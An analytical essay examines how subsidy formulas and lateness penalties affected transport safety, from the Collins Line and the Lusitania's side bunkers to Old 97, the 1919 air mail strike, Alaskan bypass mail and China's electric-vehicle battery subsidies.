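The company was in financial trouble well before the accidents. It lost about $474,000 over its first 28 voyages and paid its shareholders no dividends. At that rate of loss, it would have needed about $36,200 a voyage from the government to break even, more than the $33,000 it received under the larger subsidy. It did attract more passengers than its rival, Cunard. The New York Herald counted 4,306 Collins passengers in the first eleven months of 1852 and 2,916 for Cunard. In 1854, Cunard also had to divert many of its ships to carry troops for the Crimean War.

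The sinkings then took half of Collins's original fleet and, once Cunard's ships returned, much of his business. He had ordered an even larger ship, the Adriatic, which cost over a million dollars. Engine trouble delayed its trials for more than a year after its launch.

In December 1852, five months after the subsidy increase, an acquaintance warned Collins's bankers that opponents were organizing to cancel it. Congress probably gave its six months' notice of ending the increase in August 1856, since Hubbard and Winter report that the extra money stopped on 20 February 1857. Sloan dates the notice to August 1857, but he cites a law from the congressional session that ended in 1856. The subsidy went back to $385,000 for 20 voyages. If costs and other receipts had stayed the same as on the first 28 voyages, the company would have lost almost $340,000 a year.

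A financial crisis hit the country later in 1857, and the line stopped sailing in February 1858. At the auction that April, the only bid for the three remaining ships was $50,000, from a relative of the bankers who had financed the line. Scientific American's *The Steamships of the Collins Line* reports that the buyer also had to take on the company's debts and a government claim against it for failing to fulfil the mail contract. The article describes the claim's validity as doubtful.

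Slow lines also failed, which makes speed a less convincing explanation. The Ocean Line, an American company that carried mail to Southampton and Bremen, usually took about two weeks to reach England. Its ships also had broken shafts and damaged engines. It stopped sailing in July 1857, just after its mail contract expired, because it could not get a new subsidy. A French company, Hérout and de Handel, had a subsidy and the free use of four navy steamships, but its ships were slow, often broke down and sometimes ran short of coal.

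| Line | Public support | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, 1850–58 | $385,000 a year; $858,000 from 1852 to early 1857 | Under ten days at best | Closed a year after losing the extra money |
| Ocean Line, 1847–57 | Mail subsidy until June 1857 | About two weeks to Southampton | Closed when the subsidy ended |
| Hérout and de Handel, 1847–48 | Subsidy and four navy ships | 16 to 26 days westbound | Closed after nine round voyages |
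| Cunard, from 1840 | £60,000 a year at first; £173,340 by 1852 | About 12 days in the early years | Survived |

Atlantic steamships of this period could rarely cover their costs without public money. Collins's bigger engines and faster crossings made his line need more of it, but that was largely his choice, since he had exceeded the contract's requirements from the start. The subsidy kept the company running for years, and its withdrawal was the immediate cause of the collapse.

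A more generous rate does not explain why Cunard was the exception. Its subsidy of £173,340 (about $867,000) a year came to roughly $16,700 a round voyage with weekly sailings. Chandler counted only 84 Cunard crossings, or 42 round voyages, against Collins's 40 crossings, which would raise the figure to about $20,600. Collins received $19,250 a round voyage before 1852 and $33,000 afterwards. Cunard spent less on each ship, ordering vessels that were "plain and comfortable, not the least unnecessary expense for show". It also had ten years to establish itself before Collins's first ship sailed, and its early subsidy had helped it defeat other rivals.

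### Did the subsidy make the ships unsafe?

Cunard's record shows that a subsidised mail line could be safe. The company boasted that it had carried 100,000 passengers between 1840 and 1854 without losing one. It also claimed 7,000 voyages, which cannot be right, because even a weekly service in each direction would have meant fewer than 1,500 crossings in that time. Babcock (1931), in *Spanning the Atlantic*, says that Cunard lost neither a life nor a letter in the Atlantic trade until a torpedo sank the Lusitania. His history is friendly to the company, and he credits the record partly to the founder's Quaker ancestry.

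The difference between the lines is suggestive but could be luck. Cunard probably made about 900 crossings between 1840 and 1854, and Collins about 270 by January 1856. If every crossing had carried the same risk, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of two fatal sinkings both happening to Collins. Historians also chose to compare the two companies because Collins had lost ships, which makes the contrast look stronger than it is.

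The Collins and Cunard contracts were similar in many ways. Both governments paid for regular sailings and wanted ships that they could use in war. A report to the U.S. Congress on Cunard's first contract describes four ships of 1,200 tons that left every fortnight and crossed "with great certainty, in twelve days". According to Hansard, when the British government prepared a new contract in 1846, the Chancellor said it was needed for more frequent communication, not faster ships.

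The companies differed more in how they used their ships. American Heritage reports that Cunard could not match Collins's speed and, out of concern for safety, would not try. Collins had promoted himself as a racer for twenty years. Since both companies had mail subsidies, a subsidy alone cannot explain why only Collins raced.

Cunard's funding was also more secure. *Ocean Steam Navigation and the Ocean Post* (Project Gutenberg), an 1850s book in favour of subsidies, notes that the British government generally awarded mail contracts for twelve years and then renewed them for another twelve. Cunard therefore stood to lose many years of income if an accident cost it the contract. Collins had a ten-year contract for the basic sum, but from the end of 1854 he could count on the increase for only six months at a time. The Arctic sank three months before Congress gained the power to cancel the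 increase. Late arrivals in those months might have put it at risk, although there is no evidence that Collins told his captain to hurry.

The captain may have run fast through fog simply to get clear of it sooner, which was the usual reasoning according to American Heritage. A captain who believed this would have done the same without a subsidy. It is difficult to check whether unsubsidised Atlantic steamers did so, because there were so few. Cunard's first competitors had all failed by the end of the 1840s, and American steamers without mail contracts generally lay idle in port. Slower ships also had collisions in poor visibility. In December 1855, the Ocean Line's Washington ran aground in thick weather off the English coast, then broke a paddle wheel in a collision with a sailing ship.

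The payment for frequency may have added as much danger as any pressure for speed. The 1852 subsidy increase required Collins to sail every fortnight all year, which roughly doubled the number of winter crossings, and the Pacific disappeared on one of these. The schedule also left little time for repairs. According to American Heritage, Collins had promised five ships for 20 voyages a year, or four voyages per ship. He actually had four ships for 26 voyages, or six and a half per ship. When the Atlantic broke a paddle shaft in March 1852, even before the increase, the company had to call the Baltic back from Washington because it had no other suitable ship.

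The multitask model describes this kind of trade-off. But nobody has traced the loss of the Pacific to poor maintenance, and the Arctic sank because of a collision, so the trade-off is only a possible explanation for the losses.

The contract probably contributed most clearly to the deaths on the Arctic by not requiring better safety features. Congress had a naval constructor inspect the ships and could have required bulkheads or enough lifeboats, but its conditions concerned the ships' use in war. With these features, the Arctic might have survived the collision, as the Vesta did, or at least given more of its passengers a chance to escape.

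## What happens when public contracts penalise lateness?

Collins lost no money when one of his ships arrived late, but later American mail services penalised delay directly. The Southern Railway could lose a day's special pay for a late train, Post Office pilots could lose their jobs for refusing to fly in fog, and small airlines in Alaska could lose their cargo to a rival. These losses were immediate, whereas any single hurried trip would probably end safely.

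### The wreck of Old 97

On 27 September 1903, the Southern Railway's Fast Mail, No. 97, derailed at a curved trestle near Danville, Virginia, and fell 75 feet into a creek, killing eleven people. Popular accounts such as WorldHistory.us' *Old 97* link the train's speed to the money the company could lose if it arrived late.

The money came from a special subsidy, for which the U.S. Congress (1903) provided $142,728.75 for the year from July 1903, to pay for "necessary and special facilities" on the railways from Washington to Atlanta and New Orleans. Representative Small of North Carolina explained its purpose in a House speech reported by The Charlotte Observer (1906). Ordinary mail law required only reasonable speed, so a railway could run any timetable it thought "prudent or safe or profitable". The special pay gave the Post Office control of the timetable.

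In November 1902, the Southern Railway added train No. 97 at the Post Office's demand. It reached New Orleans in 28 hours and averaged 41 miles an hour including stops, compared with 33 hours and 35 miles an hour for the older No. 37. The subsidy therefore produced a faster train. Many other railways had once received such subsidies, but by 1906 only two routes still did. According to Small, competition and heavier traffic had made ordinary schedules fast enough elsewhere, and companies had refused to let the Post Office control their trains.

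Accounts of the penalty differ. The Raleigh Times (1906), which used Post Office files, reported that the railways earned no special pay for any day on which the trains were six minutes late at a terminal of the mail route, such as Danville. The Southern's special pay was at most about $80,000 a year, or $219 a day. Emory University's *The Flight of the Midnight Mail, 1905* mentions a $100 charge for arriving more than five minutes late on the run from Atlanta to Montgomery. Bridgeville Area Historical Society's *The Wreck of the Old 97* describes a contract with a severe penalty for every minute late into Atlanta. The Raleigh Times had the best evidence, though it described the rule three years after the wreck.

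The exact rule matters because No. 97 was already late. It had waited in Washington for another mail train, and by the time it reached Monroe, Virginia, it was 47 minutes behind according to Emory University, or an hour according to WorldHistory.us. The engineer Joseph Broady and a new crew took over there. If the limit was six minutes, Broady had to recover more than 41 minutes before Danville to save the day's pay. Danville is less than halfway along the crew's 167-mile run to Spencer, North Carolina. Mail trains usually averaged about 40 miles an hour through these hills, and Broady would have needed at least 60.

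The day's pay was therefore probably lost before Broady started, unless the Post Office judged each terminal separately. Hurrying would clearly have saved money only if the penalty grew with every minute of delay, and the evidence for a penalty of that kind is weaker.

Broady may have hurried anyway. In the ballad, he has orders to reach Spencer on time. The Southern and its rivals denied endangering crews to keep their schedules, which left Broady's driving as the explanation. He had driven the route only once before. The posted limit at the trestle was 15 miles an hour. In the ballad he is going 90, and some witnesses agreed, but later researchers estimate about 50. Even at 50, the sideways force on the curve would have been about eleven times as great as at 15, because it rises with the square of the speed.

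There is better evidence that penalties changed how other crews drove. Emory University describes engineers between Atlanta and Montgomery who often covered 175 miles in three hours instead of the scheduled four to avoid the $100 charge, averaging 58 miles an hour instead of 44. These details may be exaggerated, since they come from admiring reporters who rode in the engines and whose stories a railway company later published.

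Most mail trains faced no such pressure in 1903. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Kansas City Southern Ry. Co. v. United States* (1920) that the Post Office had long made no deductions for delays of less than 24 hours. Mail trains still crashed often. A survey cited by WorldHistory.us counted some 9,300 accidents involving them between 1876 and 1905. No. 97 had two other serious accidents in 1903, one after it hit a rock and one after a freight crew misread its orders. Without accident rates for trains with and without the special pay, nobody can say how much danger the penalty added.

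Even a $219 penalty could have made hurrying profitable if hurrying added little risk of a wreck. The railway also did not bear the whole cost of a wreck. In the act that funded the subsidy, Congress let the Postmaster General pay $1,000 of public money to the family of any railway mail clerk who died on duty.

Congress ended the subsidy for reasons that had little to do with the wreck. Opponents called it an unnecessary favour to one railway, and argued that other lines delivered the mail to Atlanta and New Orleans almost as soon without a subsidy. Representative Pou, a supporter, replied that towns along the route received their mail four to twelve hours earlier. The Charlotte Observer reported that the House voted very narrowly to keep the subsidy in April 1906, but Congress dropped it from the year's final budget. The Southern stopped running No. 97 on 1 January 1907.

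In June 1906, however, Congress directed the Postmaster General to fine any railway that broke its contract by running mail trains late. The Postmaster General had also recently ordered deductions for trains that arrived at least 15 minutes late more than a set number of times in a quarter. When the Kansas City Southern Railway objected, the Supreme Court upheld the deductions because the company had agreed to carry the mail on the conditions set by law. The new order covered far more trains than the old subsidy but was more lenient about individual trips, so a crew that slowed down once for safety might cost its company nothing.

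### The air mail strike of 1919

The Post Office began flying the mail itself in August 1918, after the Army ran a three-month trial between New York and Washington. It employed the pilots directly, so it had no contractor to fine. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, wanted flights to leave on schedule in almost any weather so that the public would trust the service. When two pilots refused to take off from a foggy field that year, he fired them immediately, according to HistoryNet. The Post Office rehired them a couple of months later.

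The aircraft made bad weather especially dangerous. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008) explains that most were war-surplus de Havillands with no radios, navigation aids or instruments. Their engines also often failed. In notes published in Air & Space Magazine's *Crossing the Alleghenies in 1919*, the pilot Jack Knight recalled the motto "The mail must go" and wrote that pilots would leave in nearly impossible weather rather than risk another plane getting through while they waited. Another part of the notes, in Smithsonian Magazine's article of the same title, describes a nervous pilot watching the fog while an irritable superintendent, determined to make him fly, waits for the mail truck.

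These pilots risked dismissal if they refused to fly and embarrassment if someone else went instead, though no one fined them for late flights. A manager on the ground could order a flight without sharing its danger, much as a shipowner could profit from a fast crossing without being on board.

In July 1919, after two weeks with 15 crashes and two deaths, Leon Smith refused to take off for Washington from the same foggy field. Praeger fired him and another pilot, Hamilton Lee, and every air mail pilot on the eastern seaboard went on strike for four days. Flying the Line's *The Airmail Pilots' Strike of 1919* credits the strike with winning concessions to end "weather pushing", the practice of ordering pilots into the air against their judgement. Under the settlement, a field manager who disagreed with a pilot about the weather would have to go up and check it himself.

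This rule made the person demanding the flight face the same fog as the pilot, which gave that person a strong reason to accept a cancellation. The service could still fly when a manager honestly believed that a pilot was being too cautious.

Deaths did not fall straight away. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three of the Post Office's first 40 pilots died in crashes in 1919 and nine in 1920, although some accounts put the total by then at half of the 40 or more. The Post Office was extending its routes across the country in 1920, so pilots flew further and over harder terrain. The settlement may have prevented some deaths even as the total rose, but it could not prevent engine failures in clear weather.

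The record soon improved. In *The memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955), Hays, who became Postmaster General in 1921, reported a performance of 98 per cent for that July and August, compared with 78 per cent of trips completed in the previous year. No pilot died on the regular transcontinental runs in those two months. Summer weather helped, and Hays was praising his own department. Still, more flights arrived and fewer pilots died, which suggests that better equipment and maintenance improved both reliability and safety.

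### Mail deadlines in Alaska

Many Alaskan villages have no road to the rest of the state, so small airlines carry their groceries and other supplies. Much of this freight travels as "bypass mail". A shipper hands at least 1,000 pounds of goods directly to an airline, which delivers them without the Postal Service handling them. This arrangement developed after parcels overwhelmed Anchorage's mail facility (USPS Office of Inspector General, *Alaska Bypass*, 2011).

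The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, studied Alaskan aviation in 1995 and reported its findings on the mail in a letter to the Postmaster General, *Safety Recommendation* (1995). Many airlines earned between 50 and 70 per cent of their annual revenue from mail. They had to carry bypass mail from Anchorage or Fairbanks to a regional hub by the end of the day after they received it, then on to the village within 24 hours. If mail missed its flight for any reason, including weather, the airline had to tell the local mail manager, who could give the mail to a competitor.

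The Postal Service had tried to allow for bad weather. In 1993, it wrote that it did not condone any employee requiring an airline to fly unsafely. One of its representatives told the Board that the time limit did not start to run until conditions made flying possible. But as soon as one airline at an airfield decided to fly, the time limit started for every airline there.

The least cautious airline could therefore set the deadline for all the others. Suppose that five airlines serve a hub and that each would independently choose to fly on one in five days of doubtful weather. At least one would fly on about 67 per cent of those days, and its flight would start the period within which the others had to fly. Knight's notes describe the same pressure among pilots in 1919, but in Alaska it also affected a company's income.

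The Board interviewed 50 pilots and managers, and about 70 per cent reported pressure in their work. When asked for the most significant source, 18 named themselves, nine named the Postal Service, five named passengers, four named management and two named other pilots. The remaining 12 gave no ranking. The Postal Service was the outside source named most often, and some of the pressure that people attributed to themselves may also have come from the mail.

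Survey respondents also answered questions about flying by sight into cloud or poor visibility, where a pilot can easily hit a hillside. Half of the 44 people who answered one question said they had done this in response to pressure at work. Of the 35 who answered another, 29 said they had done it by accident. The survey is too small to show how common the practice was across the state, and the first figure covers all kinds of work pressure, not only pressure related to the mail.

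Four of the six fatal commuter airline crashes of this kind between 1989 and 1993 involved planes carrying mail, but this could have been a coincidence because so many commuter flights carried mail. The Board did not trace any accident to a bypass mail deadline.

Other conditions were dangerous too. In a separate letter to the aviation regulator, the National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that the duty rules in theory let an operator schedule a pilot for 156 fourteen-hour days in a row. The Board's recommendations included better training in judgement and more information about airfield conditions.

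*Survey and Analysis of Air Transportation Safety Among Air Carrier Operators* (Conway, Mode and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 153 Alaskan operators and about 200 pilots at the larger ones in 2001 and 2002. Larger operators with high rates of fatal crashes were more likely than the others to depend financially on delivering bypass mail on time. This is the best evidence that the deadlines affected safety, but it does not isolate their effect, because pilots at the high-crash operators also had less experience, worked ten hours more a week and were three times as likely to fly daily into unknown weather.

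Conway and colleagues put an operator in the high-crash group if an average operator of its size would have had less than a 30 per cent chance of so many fatal crashes. Some operators in the group were therefore probably just unlucky, which would tend to hide real differences between careful and careless operators. But the survey compared the groups on many questions, so a few differences could have appeared by chance.

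### Who could afford to stop?

In all three services, someone could slow or stop a trip, but doing so usually meant risking money or a job. Broady could have slowed down, and the Southern could have told its crews that it would accept losing the $219. Before the strike, an air mail pilot could refuse a flight only by risking his job. In Alaska, nearly every operator in the survey by Conway and colleagues let its pilots cancel flights, but the company could still lose the mail if a rival flew.

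A pilot's right to cancel a flight is therefore weaker than it looks if the employer loses money when the pilot uses it. Written limits might have helped pilots resist the pressure to fly, but only 12 per cent of the larger Alaskan operators had a written list of conditions for taking off, and only 30 per cent required better weather than the legal minimum.

To remove the financial pressure from individual flights, the Safety Board recommended that the Postal Service adopt a broader standard, such as an average delivery rate over a month, or spread the mail more evenly among airlines. With 30 deliveries a month and a target of 90 per cent, for example, an airline could delay three without penalty. The Postmaster General's 1906 order on late trains had worked in a similar way. Such a standard still puts pressure on an airline that has used up its allowance, so a month of unusually bad weather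 would need a separate exemption.

The Postal Service had already received similar advice from a task force that included its own representatives. After meetings in 1992, the task force recommended changing the deadlines, mainly to save money, but the Postal Service had not acted on this by the time of the Board's letter. The deadlines seem to have changed little afterwards, since Conway and colleagues still described a next-business-day rule under which the mail went to another airline if that airline chose to fly. Few of the operators and pilots they surveyed thought changing the system would be very effective at preventing crashes. The respondents had more faith in better weather reports and training.

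Government safety programmes mostly followed that preference. Officials installed 16 remote weather cameras between 1995 and 2000. Under its Capstone programme, the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, put satellite navigation and data links into 150 commercial aircraft in western Alaska. This equipment could help pilots make safer decisions, but companies still lost just as much by waiting.

Bypass mail was still running when the USPS Office of Inspector General (2023) reported that the Postal Service did not always monitor the airlines' performance. Loose monitoring may ease the pressure, but pilots cannot count on it. The Alaska Legislature considered House Bill 269, which would have barred employers from firing or threatening aviation workers who raised safety or weather concerns in good faith, but it would not have protected the airline's mail revenue.

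## How do subsidy formulas shape design?

A subsidy that depends on what a machine can do puts pressure on its designer, and everyone who later uses the machine has to accept the resulting design. Lateness penalties, by contrast, put pressure on a crew one mail trip at a time, and the crew could in principle resist each time. Performance-linked subsidies influenced the design of Cunard's two fast liners, the Lusitania and the Mauretania, and a century later the batteries in Chinese electric cars.

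### What 24½ knots required

Cunard's early mail contracts paid for regular crossings, but most of the annual payment in its 1903 agreement depended on both new ships being able to average 24½ knots. A speaker in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1903) said the government's loan for building the ships was about double the company's real worth. *Marine Review* wrote that the speed condition was sure to cause the directors "great anxiety".

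The government wanted the speed for the Navy. The same speaker said that the First Lord of the Admiralty, the Navy's political head, had called it intolerable for any ship afloat to be faster than every ship under Admiralty control. In a war, fast German liners could have scouted for an enemy fleet or hunted British merchant ships.

An Admiralty committee estimated the cost of each extra knot of speed. Marine Review's *Burdensome Task of Greater Speed* (1903) reprinted the committee's figures from The Engineer, a London journal that had added its own estimates of the coal needed for a 3,000-mile crossing.

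| Speed (knots) | Horsepower | Building cost | Subsidy needed per year | Coal per crossing (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19,000 | £350,000 | £9,000 | 2,228 |
| 22 | 25,500 | £470,000 | £40,500 | 2,912 |
| 24 | 40,000 | £850,000 | £110,500 | 3,900 |
| 25 | 52,000 | £1,000,000 | £149,000 | 4,876 |
| 26 | 68,000 | £1,250,000 | £204,000 | 6,131 |

A 26-knot ship is 30 per cent faster than a 20-knot one but needs 3.6 times the power. For a given hull, the cube rule would only slightly more than double the power. But a faster ship also needs a bigger hull to hold its engines and coal, and the bigger hull needs still more power. The Engineer calculated that the committee's power figures rose with about the fifth power of speed.

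Even these figures were too optimistic. They imply about 46,000 horsepower for 24½ knots. The *Report* of the Wreck Commissioner's inquiry into the Lusitania lists engines of 68,000 horsepower for 24½ to 25 knots, which is about 50% more power. The finished ship displaced some 44,000 tons, whereas The Engineer had expected about 24,000 for that speed. Not all of the extra weight was due to speed, because Cunard also built six decks of passenger accommodation instead of the usual four.

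To get so much power, Cunard used steam turbines, which no one had yet built for a ship on anything like this scale. Marine Review reported a feeling in British shipping circles that the company was acting "somewhat in the dark". Cunard reduced the risk by setting up an expert committee and trying turbines first on a smaller liner, the Carmania. Turbines vibrated less than piston engines and were more reliable at high speed. Tests in an Admiralty water tank also led the designers to widen the hull by ten feet to make it more stable. In these respects, pursuing speed probably made the ships safer.

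Cunard would probably have built slower ships without the subsidy, though this is less clear. One speaker in the Commons argued that such fast ships could not make money, because otherwise British lines would never have let the Germans take the Atlantic record. Another suggested that a fast liner might lose money itself but attract passengers to the rest of the fleet. The best comparison is with White Star, Cunard's main British rival, which had no speed subsidy. Its next big liners, the Olympic and the Titanic, were larger than Cunard's but about three knots slower.

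The Mauretania held the speed record until 1929, although opponents had expected its advantage to be brief. According to Hansard, one MP warned that Germany would copy the policy and pointed out that an older Cunard ship, the Campania, had already become too slow for the Admiralty's list.

### Why the coal went along the sides

Speed determined how much coal the ships carried, but the Navy's plans for them influenced where it went. The Admiralty required the machinery to be below the waterline, where gunfire was less likely to hit it. The designers placed coal bunkers along both sides of each ship, where the coal gave the boilers some extra protection from shells. A watertight wall, or longitudinal bulkhead, separated the bunkers from the boiler rooms.

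Edward Wilding, one of the Titanic's designers, told an American court in 1915 that warships usually had this layout because dividing the hull into small spaces limited the flooding from a torpedo (Limitation of Liability Hearings, *Deposition of Edward Wilding, contd*). According to a Titanic survivor's account, reproduced in litbit.ru's *Bulkheads and water-tight compartments*, the Admiralty insisted on it for the Cunard ships. The survivor was not involved in the design, but the official report on the Lusitania also describes the ship as built to Admiralty requirements.

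In 1912, many people thought the side bunkers made Cunard's ships safer than the Titanic, and the judge who led the British inquiry into the Titanic's loss said they appeared to be an advantage. *Testimony of Edward Wilding, recalled*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, raises two serious objections. The crew took coal out of the bunkers through watertight doors, which had to stay open while the ship was steaming and might not close in an emergency. If water filled the bunkers on one side, the ship would lean so far that the crew could not lower the boats on the other side.

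The second problem follows from the size of the bunkers, which were 12 to 15 feet wide with cross-walls at most 40 feet apart. An empty section 40 feet long and 13 feet wide, flooded to a depth of 30 feet, could take in nearly 450 tons of water, centred about 37 feet from the ship's centreline. Without the longitudinal bulkhead, more water would enter, but it could spread across the hull and the ship would sink more evenly.

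Leonard Peskett, who designed the Cunard ships, defended them the next day. He told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (*Testimony of Leonard Peskett*) that hydraulic pressure closed the main bunker doors, that the crew closed them every day at noon, and that they had never failed, even with coal in the way. He also said the crew could correct a lean by flooding spaces on the other side. When he added that they could flood the engine room too, the judge called this "rather heroic". Peskett admitted that no one had run experiments to see whether it would work.

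Shipbuilders knew of the danger before the 1903 agreement. According to a newspaper report of Wilding's evidence in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, a government committee had discouraged longitudinal bulkheads in 1891. It advised giving a ship no credit for the extra compartments unless its owners could show that flooding one side would not make it lean dangerously. The British government could have required the same proof as a condition of the loan.

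### The sinking of the Lusitania

On 7 May 1915, a German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania off the coast of Ireland. The ship leaned heavily to the side the torpedo had hit and sank in 18 minutes. Of the 1,960 people on board, 1,197 died. The ship carried several dozen lifeboats and rafts, but the crew managed to launch only six.

Testifying in America soon afterwards, Wilding estimated from the ship's plan that the crew could probably still launch the boats on the high side with one bunker section flooded, but that this would be doubtful with two and impossible with three. The naval architects Hackett and Bedford, quoted in Encyclopedia Titanica's *Hull and Watertight doors*, drew on his work to consider how the Mauretania would have coped with damage like the Titanic's. They concluded that with somewhat less damage, it would have leaned by 15 to 20 degrees even if every available space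 on the other side had been flooded. If the damage had reached the second boiler room, it would have capsized, and they cite the loss of the Lusitania as proof. The Titanic, which had no longitudinal bulkheads, stayed close to upright for most of the two hours and forty minutes it took to sink.

Other accounts put more weight on the explosions. National Geographic's *How one torpedo sank the mighty Lusitania* describes a second blast, more powerful than the first, moments after the torpedo hit. The German government blamed the ship's cargo of ammunition, and a burst steam pipe is another possible cause. Scientific American's 1915 coverage, quoted in its *Sinking the Lusitania, Part 2*, rejected the ammunition explanation because rifle cartridges would do little damage, and argued that one torpedo carried enough explosive to sink the ship that fast. rmslusitania.info's *second explosion* reports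 an objection to this argument, which is that the same submarine had sunk two much smaller ships, the Candidate and the Centurion, the day before, and both took much longer to go down.

These explanations are compatible. The explosions account for the hole in the hull, and the side bunkers help explain why the ship leaned so far and so soon. Without the bunkers, the Lusitania might still have sunk, but the crew could probably have launched more boats, so the bunkers probably added to the deaths, though nobody can say by how much.

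The speed target was a more distant cause. It made the boiler rooms long and the bunkers large, but the ship's planned use in war favoured putting the coal along the sides. By 1915, Cunard had shut down six of the Lusitania's 25 boilers to save coal, and the ship was doing about 18 knots when the torpedo hit. This was below the speed the government had paid for, but the ship still had the hull designed for that speed. The Mauretania sailed until 1934, some seven years after its payments were due to end.

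### China's subsidy for energy density

China began subsidising electric vehicles for public fleets in a few cities in 2009 and extended the subsidy nationwide in 2013, according to *China Announced 2020–2022 Subsidies for New Energy Vehicles* (2020) by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. S&P Global puts total government support from 2009 to 2017 at 390 billion yuan ($58.3 billion). The money attracted hundreds of manufacturers, and a government investigation in 2016 found that some had claimed it fraudulently.

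From January 2017, the government made the subsidy depend more on energy density, the amount of energy a battery stores for its weight. ICCT's *Adjustment to Subsidies for New Energy Vehicles in China* (2017) explains that minimum requirements were meant to exclude outdated technology, while the payment rose with performance above the minimum. The central government calculated the subsidy by multiplying a rate based on the car's range by a factor for the energy density of its battery pack, with further adjustments for energy use and battery size. The table shows the main rules for battery-powered passenger cars, with density in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg).

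| Year | Minimum density | Multiplier for density | Rate for a 300 km car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 90 | 1.0, or 1.1 above 120 | 44,000 yuan |
| 2018 | 105 | 0.6 from 105, 1.0 from 120, 1.1 from 140, 1.2 from 160 | 45,000 yuan |
| 2019 | 125 | 0.8 from 125, 0.9 from 140, 1.0 from 160 | 18,000 yuan |
| 2020 | 125 | As in 2019 | 16,200 yuan |

wattEV2Buy's *China EV Sales* gives the same two lower steps for 2019 but says that cars above 160 Wh/kg earned double, which looks like a mistake for the full rate.

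The subsidy rose in steep steps. In 2018, a car with a 300 km range earned 27,000 yuan with a 119 Wh/kg battery and 45,000 yuan with a 120 Wh/kg battery. Reaching 140 Wh/kg added another 4,500 yuan. The basic rate also rose in steps with range, from 34,000 yuan for a car that could travel 299 km to 45,000 yuan for one that could travel 300 km.

Manufacturers chose mainly between two types of lithium battery. Iron-phosphate cells are cheap and stable but relatively heavy. Ternary cells, whose positive electrode contains nickel, cobalt and either manganese or aluminium, store more energy for their weight, especially if they are high in nickel. *Chinese NEV Policies Drive Transition Toward More Advanced Batteries*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that ternary cells made up 22.8 per cent of the battery capacity in new Chinese electric vehicles in 2016, 43.5 per cent in 2017 and 54.1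 per cent in the first nine months of 2018. Before 2017, the large carmaker BYD had used iron-phosphate cells in all its bestselling models in China. CSIS attributes the change to the subsidy rules.

The timing supports this, but the subsidy was not the only influence. Drivers also wanted more range, and most carmakers in Europe and the United States were already using nickel-based cells without any reward for energy density. Without the subsidy, China's carmakers might have made the same change more slowly, but so much money depended on one or two watt-hours per kilogram that they had good reason to change quickly.

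### Fires and the return of iron-phosphate cells

In thermal runaway, a battery cell gets hot enough to start chemical reactions that release more heat, which can spread to neighboring cells. Ternary cells are more prone to this than iron-phosphate cells because their positive electrode releases oxygen when it overheats, while iron phosphate holds its oxygen more tightly. Adding nickel to a ternary electrode lowers the temperature at which it releases oxygen. Packing more energy into each kilogram also leaves less material to absorb the heat from a failing cell.

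Chinese officials knew about the risk before they changed the formula. In January 2016, the industry ministry stopped approving buses with ternary batteries for the subsidy because of concerns about fires. It began approving them again in 2017 if they passed safety tests at an outside laboratory. The suspension did not cover passenger cars, and a year after it began, the government started paying extra for the denser batteries that ternary cells made possible.

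In 2019, China's national monitoring platform for electric vehicles reported 79 safety incidents over about three months. Of the vehicles involved, 86 per cent had ternary batteries and 7 per cent had iron-phosphate ones. Comparing the risks also requires knowing how common each type was on the road. If 60 per cent of vehicles had ternary batteries and the rest had iron-phosphate ones, a ternary vehicle would have been about eight times as likely to have an incident. If 92 per cent had ternary batteries, the two types would have been about equally risky. Ternary vehicles also tended to be newer and to travel further on a charge, so drivers may have used them differently.

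Individual fires are not always evidence against the chemistry either. After several of its cars caught fire in 2019, the carmaker NIO recalled 4,803 vehicles because a badly placed cable inside the battery could cause a short circuit. A short circuit can start a fire in any lithium battery, but the fire is more likely to become severe if the cells release oxygen. The subsidy may also have contributed by giving manufacturers new targets every year and less time to test each battery. Ouyang Minggao, a battery researcher at Tsinghua University, was among the engineers who warned that the rush to increase energy density was a safety risk.

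Officials then partly changed course. In June 2019, the industry ministry told manufacturers to check their electric vehicles for safety hazards. A subsidy notice summarised in IEA's *Financial Subsidy Policy for the Promotion and Application of New Energy Vehicles* (2021) lists stronger quality supervision "to ensure vehicle safety" among five priorities. But the first was to improve the technical indicators, and ICCT (2019) found that the new rules raised the minimum energy density again and required a range of at least 250 km.

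The 2019 change to the subsidy amounts mattered more. According to InsideEVs' *China Reduces Electric Car Subsidies, Increases Vehicle Tech Requirements*, the government replaced five range bands with two and paid 18,000 yuan for cars in the lower one. For a car with a 300 km range, raising battery density from 130 to 165 Wh/kg added 9,000 yuan to the subsidy in 2018 but only 3,600 in 2019, which was less likely to cover the higher price of ternary cells. In 2020, the government left the density steps unchanged for the first time since introducing them.

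Iron-phosphate batteries also improved. In 2020, BYD introduced one with long, thin cells that fit directly into the pack, which saved weight and brought the pack to about 140 Wh/kg. Iron-phosphate cells regained the majority of new battery capacity in 2021, a year before the national subsidy ended. The industry had changed its main chemistry twice in about five years, but cars already sold kept their batteries, just as existing ships kept their hulls.

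### What the economic studies measure

Economists have studied how China's subsidy affected sales more closely than how it affected safety. Zhang, Burke and Wang (2024) collected monthly registrations in 316 Chinese cities from 2016 to 2019 and divided the cars into eight classes by range. Because the subsidy differed by city, month and range, they could compare similar cars that received different amounts. This is a good way to estimate how many more electric cars people bought because of the subsidy, but registration data do not include later fires.

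The same steps in the formula could help answer the safety question. Researchers could compare the number of fires per kilometre driven for models just above the 2018 threshold of 120 Wh/kg and models just below it. They would also need to know which manufacturers had changed their batteries to cross the threshold, since a careful manufacturer might find this easier than a careless one. Fires are so rare that the study would need records from hundreds of thousands of cars.

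Rules for ordinary cars show that payments and targets based on a product's attributes can have unintended effects on safety. Japan set less demanding fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and manufacturers made some models heavier to qualify for them. Heavier cars are more dangerous to the people they hit, so the targets also increased the risk on the roads.

### The liner United States

The American liner United States, which entered service in 1952, was even faster than Cunard's ships. On its first voyage, it took the speed record by crossing the Atlantic eastbound at an average of 35.59 knots. But its specification also covered fire and flooding. The government paid about $50 million of the $78 million construction cost so that the Navy could convert the ship to carry some 14,000 troops.

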